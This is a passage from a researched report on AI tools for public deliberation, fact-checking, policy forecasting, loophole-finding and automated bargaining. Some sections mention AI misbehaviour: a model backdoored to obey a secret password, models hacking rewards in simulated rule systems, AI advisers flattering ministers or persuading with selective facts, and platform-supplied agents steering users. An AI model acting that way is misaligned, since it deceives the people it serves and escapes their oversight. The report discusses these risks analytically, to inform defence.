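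Both formulas depend on how the software divides people into groups. If Polis had treated the whole town as one group, the ban on cars would have won. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants and tried to reproduce the groups from the final votes. In 42 of the 112 conversations where this was possible, the recomputed number of groups differed from Polis's and was usually higher. Polis updates its map continuously and starts each update from the last one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. Neither number is necessarily right, but an organiser should be careful about announcing that the public has split into two camps. Gelauff recommends running a fresh analysis after voting closes.

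Organisers also have more influence than the format suggests. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of all statements participants submitted, though the share was much lower in a typical conversation. The software has influence too, because it chooses what people see next. Its formula favours statements that are new, that separate the groups or that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone opposed. A statement that is unpopular at first may therefore have little chance to recover. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

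### Community Notes

The social network X uses bridging to decide which corrections to display. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Birdwatch* (2022), by Wojcik and colleagues, introduced the model behind the system. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

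Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate, and iₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The last term, fᵤ × fₙ, captures shared viewpoint. The algorithm uses only the ratings to give each user a position fᵤ and each note a position fₙ on a scale from negative to positive. If the two positions have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up.

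The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, but it penalizes large values, five times as heavily for the i terms as for the f terms. It therefore attributes a high rating to shared viewpoint wherever the data allow. Suppose raters fall into two camps, at +1 and −1, and a note gets ratings 0.6 above what its raters usually give. If those raters are all in the +1 camp, the algorithm attributes five sixths of the excess to viewpoint, and iₙ cannot rise above 0.1. If both camps rate the note this highly, viewpoint cannot explain the excess, and iₙ rises towards 0.6 as ratings come in.

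X displays a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks. The penalty also holds iₙ down while there are few ratings. According to a formula in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40 if both camps rate it 0.6 above their usual level, and nine if they rate it 0.8 above. Another limitation is that the scale has only one dimension. X chose this to avoid reading too much into sparse data, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), but as a result the model can miss a disagreement that cuts across the main political divide.

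Studies of the notes themselves are encouraging. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system, cites a study that found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. It also cites one study in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes cut the spread of such posts by 62% on average.

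However, most notes never appear, and the rest tend to appear late. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Earlier studies found that about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by the time its note became visible, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one. If a note arrives after 80% of the engagement and halves the rest, it reduces the total by 10%. Across all posts with a proposed note, the reduction is about 1%. This rough estimate assumes all posts are equally popular, but it is consistent with a study that found limited effects on overall engagement with misinformation as X introduced the programme.

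The delay comes from both writing and rating. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. AI can speed up the writing. X began to accept notes from AI writers in September 2025, and a year later it was displaying 86% more notes a day. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed. People still decide which notes appear by rating them. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker found that 13% of their AI writer's notes were rated helpful enough to appear, compared with 18% of human notes. But raters judged only 1.1% of the AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human ones. The AI notes also tended to arrive later, which left less time for people to rate them.

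The supply of human raters has not kept up with the number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes grew 1.59-fold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%, which suggests that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had failed only the 0.40 threshold and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. X's AI writer partly compensates by deleting its own notes when the first few ratings are poor, so that raters spend less time on them.

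Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025 and has had less success with it. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that community notes are no match* reports that Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months in the United States. Over the same period, Meta used the work of professional fact-checkers to label around 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of the labeled posts may repeat the same claim, but the difference in reach is still very large. Meta's Oversight Board, in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, concluded that notes could improve online discussion if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation, but warned against introducing them in some places, such as countries with repressive governments.

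### AI mediators

Bridging can only choose among statements that someone has already written, while an AI mediator writes new ones. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper by Tessler and colleagues, describes the procedure. Participants write their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings to simulate an election. The participants then read the winning statement and write critiques, which the system uses to revise it.

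The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 UK residents. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that participants rated the AI's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. Their views also moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator, and the revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority. But the margin was modest. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), slightly more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, where 50% would mean no preference. The underlying model, Chinchilla, is several generations old, so a mediator built today would probably write better statements.

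It is less clear what a group can do with a statement once it has one. The ratings measured whether people liked the text, not whether they would vote for a policy based on it or pay for that policy. People may also converge on a statement because the AI wrote it persuasively, even if it is wrong.

Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper relates the mediator to the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that it is hard to combine broad participation, serious deliberation and an equal say for everyone. Polis offers breadth, but its participants mostly click through statements. The Habermas Machine asks people to write, read and criticise, which takes much more effort. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the main limit. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read its drafts and come back as the discussion develops. Gelauff's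 data support this. The median first visit to a Polis conversation lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants are known to have returned.

*Habermolt* has AI delegates deliberate in people's place, with each delegate representing one person. This saves time, but the result is only as good as each delegate's picture of the person it represents. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes a less drastic approach, in which AI facilitators quickly find the main points of agreement and disagreement and the group's members still make the decision.

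### Public exercises

Taiwan has the longest-running national use of Polis. In 2014, mass protests by the Sunflower Movement led the government to ask g0v, a community of civic programmers, for a better way to consult the public. The resulting process combined Polis with other software and face-to-face meetings, as the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* describes.

The first test, in August 2015, was a consultation on whether Uber's UberX service should have to follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars. vTaiwan's consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, described the aim to participants as finding the different groups of opinion and what they had in common, not counting how many people took each side. The organisers would then ask the transport ministry to respond.

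Finding common ground among participants did not settle the conflict between Uber and the government, which went on for years. In December 2016, Taiwan's legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, or about $780,000, which Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) describes as the highest in the world. The fines do not necessarily contradict the consultation, because people who want Uber to follow the law might well support penalties for breaking it. In 2017 Uber agreed with the ministry to resume business through rental-car companies. Nearly two years later, the ministry proposed new rules for rental cars, and Uber protested in *Government Must Bear Responsibility for Changing Rules* that they would devastate its partners.

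vTaiwan also had a narrow scope. It concentrated on issues with an online element, such as internet alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent, where ordinary lawmaking had stalled. In a more recent exercise on AI regulation, Polis found five groups of opinion. Yang and Bachmann explain in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) that the organisers arranged the most divisive statements into a decision tree, which then guided the discussion at a meeting in person.

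Officials in Warren County, Kentucky, ran a much larger local exercise in early 2025. The county expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050, and it asked people in and around Bowling Green what they wanted to see there. The BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports that nearly 8,000 residents contributed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes in a month. Polis collected the votes, and Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

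Eight groups of volunteers then compared the results with their own ideas and wrote recommendations. In April 2026 the initiative presented nine priorities to the county's governing body. One includes developing the riverfront, an idea that had drawn over 80% positive feedback, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*. Since the volunteers were community leaders who had been planning since 2023, it is hard to tell how much the million votes influenced the priorities. The votes may have affected their order more than which ones made the list.

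### Objections

Critics often complain that these tools favour bland statements. Connor (2026) argues in *Computing consensus* that Polis and language models create "illusions of consensus", in which generic statements hide real conflicts. Connor describes a Dutch civic association that abandoned Polis after one trial. Its leader saw no connection among the statements Polis had labelled as consensus, and thought real consensus could only come from people talking in person. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a similar criticism of the Habermas Machine by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

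"Our town should be a good place to live" would score close to 1 in Polis and beat every actual policy. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement, so we learn little from agreement alone. To remedy this, organisers can ask narrower questions and use the whole map of opinion, including the disagreements, as vTaiwan did for AI regulation. They can also publish several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* mentions work by Fish and colleagues (2025) on choosing a set of statements that represents a range of opinions in proportion. In a randomised trial that Gelauff describes, participants felt better represented by another algorithm's summary than by the one from Polis, which supports trying alternatives.

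Participants are also rarely typical of the public. The 8,000 people who took part in Bowling Green were volunteers and made up about 5% of the county's population. Polis identifies people by a browser cookie, so one person with two devices can count as two. Bridging corrects for one kind of imbalance, unequal turnout between groups. Suppose the group that likes the ban on cars sends 900 people and the other group sends 100. Total support for the ban rises from 57.5% to 87.5%, but its score stays at 0.19, because Polis multiplies together the share of supporters in each group.

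No formula can correct for a group that doesn't take part. Organisers can instead recruit a representative sample, as Anthropic did when it used Polis to ask about a thousand American adults what principles a language model should follow. They can also combine an open consultation with a smaller assembly. In 2022 Austria ran five Polis conversations, with more than 5,000 participants, alongside a national climate assembly that met over six weekends.

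Manipulation is harder to deal with. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted on X, and research showing that accounts can fake agreement across the political divide. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's defences, including detecting cliques of raters and waiting for more ratings before finalising a note's status. Bridging is still harder to cheat than a plain vote count, because an attacker needs accounts that look credible on both sides, not just many accounts.

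Changes that make the system faster can also make it easier to abuse. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five notes that X published earlier. Used alongside X's existing rules, this would have published 39% more notes. In tests of the proposal, the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress fell from 24.4% to 5.6%, but the share that five accounts could get published rose from 4.0% to 17.7%. A platform has to decide whether it is worse for attackers to suppress notes or to get them published, and the answer may be different during an election.

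The last objection is that governments can consult people and then ignore them. Community Notes avoids this because X has committed in advance to displaying any note that passes. Public consultations seldom come with such a promise. vTaiwan requires staff from the responsible agencies to take part, so officials have to listen, but they don't have to act on the results. A government could go further and promise a public answer by a fixed date, or a vote on the highest-scoring proposals. Making the results binding would be hard to justify when the participants chose themselves, so a stronger duty to act makes sense mainly when they are a representative sample.

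Even a purely advisory consultation can sometimes be enough to get two sides to cooperate. In a stag hunt, learning that majorities on both sides support the same proposal gives each side less reason to wait for the other. This helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma.

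## AI advice and forecasts for policymakers

After a public consultation, officials still have to read the replies, work out what each option would do, and write rules that people cannot easily get around. AI can help with all three, though its record is much stronger for reading and forecasting than for testing rules. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks AI could eventually also make bad policy harder for politicians to defend.

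### Reading consultation responses

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample, draw up a list of themes and then tag every response with the themes it mentions. Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, drafts the list, which policy staff edit before the tool tags the responses. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar tool.

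Both teams measured errors with the F1 score. Suppose a tool tags a response with themes A and B, while a human chooses A, B and C. Both of the tool's tags are right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three themes, so its recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.8.

The table combines results from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which used a consultation on disability benefits, and the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

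| Comparison | Responses | Did people see the tool's tags first? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 70,738 | Yes | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers of the same response | 17,000 | Yes | 0.710 |
| Transport tool and researchers | 9,098 | No | 0.75 |
| Transport tool and reviewers | 720 | Yes | 0.93 |

Consult's tags matched reviewers' tags more closely than the reviewers' tags matched each other, and the Incubator concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process. But the test favours Consult, because every reviewer started from its tags and edited them, spending a median of 19 seconds on each response. They left the tags unchanged 73% of the time. If two people independently edit the same draft at that rate, both leave it unchanged only 53% of the time, so they will usually differ from each other more than from the draft. A mediocre tool with hurried reviewers could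 produce the same pattern.

The transport department's blind test is more informative. On average, researchers had not chosen 29% of the themes its tool assigned, and the tool missed 10% of the themes they had chosen. The tool scored much higher in a test where people saw its tags first. Deference to the tool may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests used different responses, but the difference is still a reason not to treat Consult's 0.816 as a measure of accuracy.

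Errors in tagging matter less if officials mainly want to know which concerns are most common. On average, reviewers' edits to Consult's tags moved a theme by only half a place in the rankings. Missing a theme is more serious. Without human help, the transport tool found 124 of the 165 themes researchers had identified (about 75%). A count of themes can also hide the most useful reply, such as one from an engineer who explains why a proposed rule would not work. The transport tool lists rare themes separately, but an official still has to notice when one of them is decisive.

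The department estimates that its tool, Consult, saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation. Demand for the tool exceeded capacity in July 2026, and the government planned to offer it to all departments in 2027, according to its sign-up page, *Consult* (2026).

### Forecasting the effects of a policy

Researchers commonly grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain the event will happen.

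ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses this score to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. It takes some questions from prediction platforms and generates others automatically from databases of figures such as share prices. It adjusts the scores for difficulty because the humans and the newest AI systems have not answered the same questions. Epoch AI explains that the public leaderboard converts the adjusted scores to a scale on which 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect.

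The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model at the time, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put it at least this far behind 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the results are consistent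 with parity but do not prove it.

The human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that those forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss a question do better. The objection is reasonable, despite the firm's commercial interest.

Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid using an old baseline because its professional forecasters compete in the same season as the bots. The table shows how a team of bots scored against the professionals (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A score of zero means a tie.

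| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Human professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually. It also matters which bots a government uses. The summer score is for a team of the ten best, while a team of all 274 scored −12.1. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the agents.

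The best AI systems are therefore about as good as skilled humans at ordinary forecasting questions, and far quicker and cheaper. But ministers mostly need what *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. AI did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that AI had probably improved but still trailed the top superforecasters.

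Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a minister asks whether flu deaths will be higher next month if the government closes schools. The correct answer may be yes, because governments close schools when an outbreak is already bad. But the minister wants to know how closing schools would affect the number of deaths. A forecaster can get closer to this by holding other factors fixed, such as the number of cases and the weather. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to work through but manageable for an AI.

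At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. Researchers at the institute plan to test the idea in *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Until there are results, a finance minister has good reason to trust an AI's forecast of next year's unemployment rate more than its forecast of how a tax cut would change that rate.

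### Looking for loopholes in draft rules

Lawmakers also have to predict how people will respond to the exact wording of a rule. Forethought calls tools that help people understand how rules will work in practice "charter tech". It imagines a program that reads a constitution, charter or policy and models who would hold power and what each party would gain. The program would forecast how the rules might fail, search for ways to abuse them, and propose safer wording that keeps the drafters' intent.

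Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a prototype for tax law. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers translate selected laws into formal rules. These determine what a company can do, such as set up a subsidiary or license a patent, and what tax it then owes.
2. They describe a starting point, in this case an American company with a valuable patent.
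3. A search program generates many possible corporate structures and calculates the profit after tax from each.
4. The researchers keep the structures that do the same business in the same countries, rank them by profit, and check which laws the most profitable ones rely on.

The program found sharp jumps in after-tax profit between different ways of arranging a company's subsidiaries. These jumps pointed to loopholes, because in a tax system without loopholes, companies doing the same business would earn roughly the same profit after tax. The most profitable structures relied on two provisions of Dutch law covering dealings with low-tax places such as Bermuda. Both provisions were part of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

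This result is promising, but the researchers knew which scheme they were looking for and chose the laws accordingly. Searching an entire tax code would be much harder, because someone would first have to turn it into formal rules, and courts may disagree about what a provision means. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), language models instead learned by trial and error inside simulated rule systems, and rediscovered loopholes that real institutions had already found and closed. The paper suggests that regulators could test bills this way before passing them, with experts checking every loophole a model proposes.

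Companies and their lawyers can use the same tools to look for loopholes. Suppose a draft law has ten loopholes and a tool has an 80% chance of finding each one. The government can expect to close eight, but has only about an 11% chance of closing all ten, and a tax adviser needs to find only one that remains. However, the government can use the tool first. If the adviser's tool tends to miss the same loopholes, it will mostly find ones the government has already closed. This advantage fades as models improve, so governments would have to keep testing laws after they pass.

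### Advice that opponents can check

Better forecasts achieve little if politicians ignore them. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman argues that trustworthy AI advice would make forecasts harder to ignore. His argument is mainly about policies that fail even by the standards of the people who choose them.

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which did more than $10 trillion of damage. Governments could have saved lives and a lot of money by paying more to get vaccines slightly earlier. The United States spent heavily on producing vaccines before trials had finished, though Shulman thinks it should have spent at least ten times more. European governments haggled over prices, and Shulman estimates that they lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

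Shulman attributes part of this to how voters assign blame. Suppose a minister can order a vaccine that has an even chance of working. If the minister orders it and it fails, the scandal lowers the minister's poll numbers by ten points. Waiting lowers them by only two, because few voters can tell how many deaths the delay caused. Ordering therefore loses the minister five points on average, so the minister waits, even if the vaccine would be worth many times its price.

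If everyone knows that a trusted AI recommended placing the order, a minister who followed the advice and was unlucky might lose three points, while one who ignored it might lose six. Ordering would then lose the minister 1.5 points on average and become the safer choice. Shulman thinks that even 5% of voters taking such advice seriously could have an enormous effect on elections.

Advice could also help leaders who already want the right outcome. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election. An AI adviser could have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, and pointed out which committees were causing delays. Local officials in Wuhan might have reported the outbreak sooner if they could have cited an AI's advice in their defense.

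Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objects that politics is about power as well as understanding. An opposition party might ask its own AI how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replies that most people would find this appalling, and that such sabotage works only when voters blame the wrong party, which AI could help them avoid by working out who was responsible. This reply is fair when the public broadly agrees on what it wants, but less convincing when voters disagree about aims, such as how much freedom to give up to prevent infections.

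The argument depends on whether people who distrust each other can test that the advice is honest. If ChatGPT recommends lenient regulation of OpenAI, the company that makes it, nobody should trust that recommendation without checking it. Shulman proposes that each side train its own model or have experts it trusts audit one. Each side can score its model on predictions that later prove true or false, and examine the model's internal workings for signs that its answers match what it internally represents as true. If rival parties' models then give the same answers, including ones the parties' own supporters dislike, even a voter who doesn't understand the technology has a reason to believe those answers.

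Getting AI advice it can trust is harder for a country that is far behind in AI. It cannot train its own advanced model, and the leading country may refuse to hand one over for inspection because its lead gives it bargaining power. Inspection might not be enough anyway, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret password, after which it obeys someone else. Shulman compares this with Windows, which foreign governments can examine but cannot check for every flaw. He therefore wants governments to fund research on detecting such backdoors. They need this research anyway to be sure that their contractors' AI systems will obey them.

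### Shared errors, flattery and persuasion

Agreement between rival models is good evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. Suppose three models each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. All three will be wrong together only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they have all learned the same mistakes from the same data. Their agreement will look equally convincing to a minister in both cases.

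AI forecasters share sources. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The firm also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market at predicting American interest rates, largely by following the market. If traders begin to rely on similar systems, errors could pass back and forth between the AI systems and the market. The best human and AI forecasters have also both underestimated AI's progress year after year. Among the failures Alexander lists is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

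The same concern applies to consultations. When each department hires its own analysts, they miss different things, but if every department uses Consult, all of the departments could miss the same kind of argument. Departments could guard against this by having people read a random sample of responses before they see the tool's output.

Flattery could undermine AI advice even when a model has the right information. Shulman notes that few people would pay for a service that openly lies to them, but many prefer news that supports their side. Ministers may likewise prefer an AI that tells them their plan is sound to one that finds its flaws. The danger is greater in a dictatorship, where officials might use AI to strengthen loyalty to the party line and then promote the people it influenced most. Future leaders could then believe the propaganda. Shulman still expects AI to improve public understanding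 overall, but thinks it will make things either much better or much worse.

An official can test an AI for bias by swapping the parties in a question, a method based on one of Shulman's rules for good reasoning. For example, the official can ask about the minister's plan as if the opposition had proposed it, and see whether the AI's assessment changes. This would reveal a bias towards one side, but not a tendency to praise every plan.

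A separate problem is that a model can persuade people even when it is wrong. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman warns that AI could make propaganda for fringe positions much cheaper and more convincing. For example, very few scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, but AI could produce any amount of polished, consistent material supporting that view.

Propaganda can consist entirely of true statements. A newspaper can stir up hatred of a group by reporting one true incident after another, even if the group's members behave no worse than anyone else. Shulman suggests that AI could help expose such propaganda. A model could predict what readers will come to believe from an article, and compare those beliefs with facts that are easy to check, such as official statistics.

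An AI adviser could mislead a minister by choosing which true facts to mention. Shulman's argument depends on good advice being persuasive, but bad advice can be persuasive too. The minister could ask a second model to argue the other side, but if one model is much better at debating, it may win with the weaker case.

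## Finding bargains and making promises binding

Even when everyone knows which outcome is best for a group, its members have to agree on who will pay for it. Suppose a factory's night shift is worth £500 a week to its owner, and the noise costs each of 100 nearby residents £8, or £800 in total. Ending the night shift would leave the town £300 a week better off. If the factory has the right to make noise, the residents could each pay the owner £6.50 a week to end the shift. The owner would then get £650 instead of £500, and each resident would be £1.50 better off.

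The economist Ronald Coase argued that people would reach such deals on their own if bargaining were free. He treated this as a benchmark, because real bargaining has transaction costs. Someone has to find the residents, learn what quiet is worth to each of them, agree a price, collect the money and check that the factory stays quiet. If this costs £5 a head, the town would spend £500 to gain £300, so the noise goes on. At 10p a head, the town would spend £10 and come out £290 ahead. The deal is worth making at any cost below £3 a head.

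Governments often deal with such conflicts with one rule for everyone. A ban on night work requires no bargaining with the residents, but it ends night shifts that are worth far more than the quiet.

### Delegates that bargain

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI could make bargaining easy enough to replace many such rules. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines that everyone has an AI delegate that knows their preferences in detail, for example that they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays. If a delivery lorry wants to use a street where a child has asthma, the family's delegate quotes a price for the diesel fumes, and the lorry's delegate compares it with the cost of a detour. The residents' delegates can drop the price to zero for a neighbour in labour who needs to reach a hospital.

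Delegates could also organise people who are too scattered to organise themselves, which is the problem Olson saw in large groups. If a factory wants to emit more pollution, the delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price.

When a deal needs everyone's consent, one person can hold out for a very high price. Krier suggests that homeowners negotiating with a developer each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept. Software would then make the developer a single offer, with the same price for every homeowner. Krier argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, because a higher figure could prevent the deal but not raise the payment.

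This isn't true of whoever has the highest figure. Suppose three homeowners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £60,000. The lowest common price that satisfies all three is £60,000 each, or £180,000 in total, and the third homeowner can push it up by asking for £70,000. A developer willing to pay at most £120,000 would give up the deal, although separate payments totalling £90,000 would have satisfied everyone. Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but also penalise anyone who really does value their home highly.

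Krier doesn't expect bargaining to replace the state. Courts would still have to act if the delivery company refused to pay, and no one should be allowed to release a deadly pathogen, however much they offer to pay.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more guarded. They agree that AI agents could find partners, negotiate and monitor deals at very low cost. They think this could make better kinds of market practical, such as job-matching systems that need each person to rank thousands of options. But they also expect firms to respond by making prices harder to compare. A platform might supply its customers' agents and use them to steer customers towards products that suit the platform. Many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to do so. Shahidi and colleagues leave the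 overall effect on welfare an open question.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, is paying teams to build tools for such delegates. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for the programme, divides a delegate's work into four components:

1. Requirement gathering turns a user's vague wishes into precise rules about what the delegate may do and reveal.
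2. Negotiation combines the rules of the different parties into a shared set that all of them accept.
3. A security reasoner chooses or designs a safe procedure for carrying out the deal, which might use zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware.
4. A report gives the user a short account of what happened, which they can check.

The programme has a budget of nearly £50m. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page, it will include an arena, a physical space in the UK where AI agents run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA plans to score agents on how well they complete their tasks and follow their users' security rules. Rival "red teams" will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. The arena has no results yet because its opening, first planned for the third quarter of 2026, is now expected in early 2027. ARIA has already funded some projects on tools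 and theory, and it reviews new applications every quarter.

ARIA believes it can make progress on coordination separately from the problems of making delegates capable and faithful to their users. This seems doubtful for requirement gathering, which depends on understanding what the user wants. A delegate that misunderstands its user could commit them to a bad deal, and better security would make that deal harder to escape.

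### A limit that computing power does not remove

In the noise example, everyone knew what the night shift and the quiet were worth. In practice, the factory's owner might claim that the night shift earns £700, and the residents might pretend that the noise hardly bothers them.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this kind of secrecy makes some missed trades unavoidable. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an object. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, either side can refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidises them, then no bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

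Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller has a reason to ask for more than their valuation, and the buyer has a reason to offer less than theirs. Asking for more makes a sale less likely but gets the seller a better price if it goes through. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, the seller asks for two thirds of their valuation plus £25, and the buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus £8.33.

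| Seller's valuation | Buyer's valuation | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £80 | £38.33 | £61.67 | They trade at £50 |
| £40 | £60 | £51.67 | £48.33 | No trade, and they lose a £20 gain |

The buyer and seller trade only if the buyer values the object at least £25 more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure achieves larger gains on average. This procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these offer the least gain, so it still captures about 84% of the possible gains. Kang and Vondrák calculate in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (2019) that fixing the price at £50, and letting each side accept or refuse, captures 75%.

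The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* gives the intuition. A buyer will reveal their valuation honestly only if they receive the entire gain from the trade, and the same is true of the seller. The average possible gain here is £16.67 per encounter, including encounters where there is nothing to gain. Getting both sides to be honest would require paying them twice that in total, so an outsider would have to supply the other £16.67.

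Faster computers don't solve this, because each side profits from hiding how much it values a deal, and a cleverer delegate would hide it better. Delegates could do more if they could prove what a deal is worth to their users. For example, a factory's accounts might show what its night shift earns. But no document shows how much a resident values sleep, and residents could lie about that even to their own delegates.

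The losses shrink when many buyers and sellers compete. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites studies which found that trade approaches full efficiency as a market grows. Competition does not help when a deal needs the consent of many people at once. *Myerson & Satterthwaite (1983)*, a web page about the theorem, cites work by Kominers and Weyl (2012) that extends the impossibility result to a buyer who, like Krier's developer, must assemble land from several owners.

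### Making promises binding

A bargain is also useless if either side expects the other to break it. One remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have done what they promised. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each party gets 4 if both comply, but one can get 7 by cheating. If both first deposit 4, and a cheater loses the deposit, cheating on a compliant partner brings only 7 − 4 = 3. The deposit has to exceed the gain from cheating, which limits what escrow can do. A country that could win a war by breaking a treaty would have to find someone it trusted to hold a deposit worth more than the victory.

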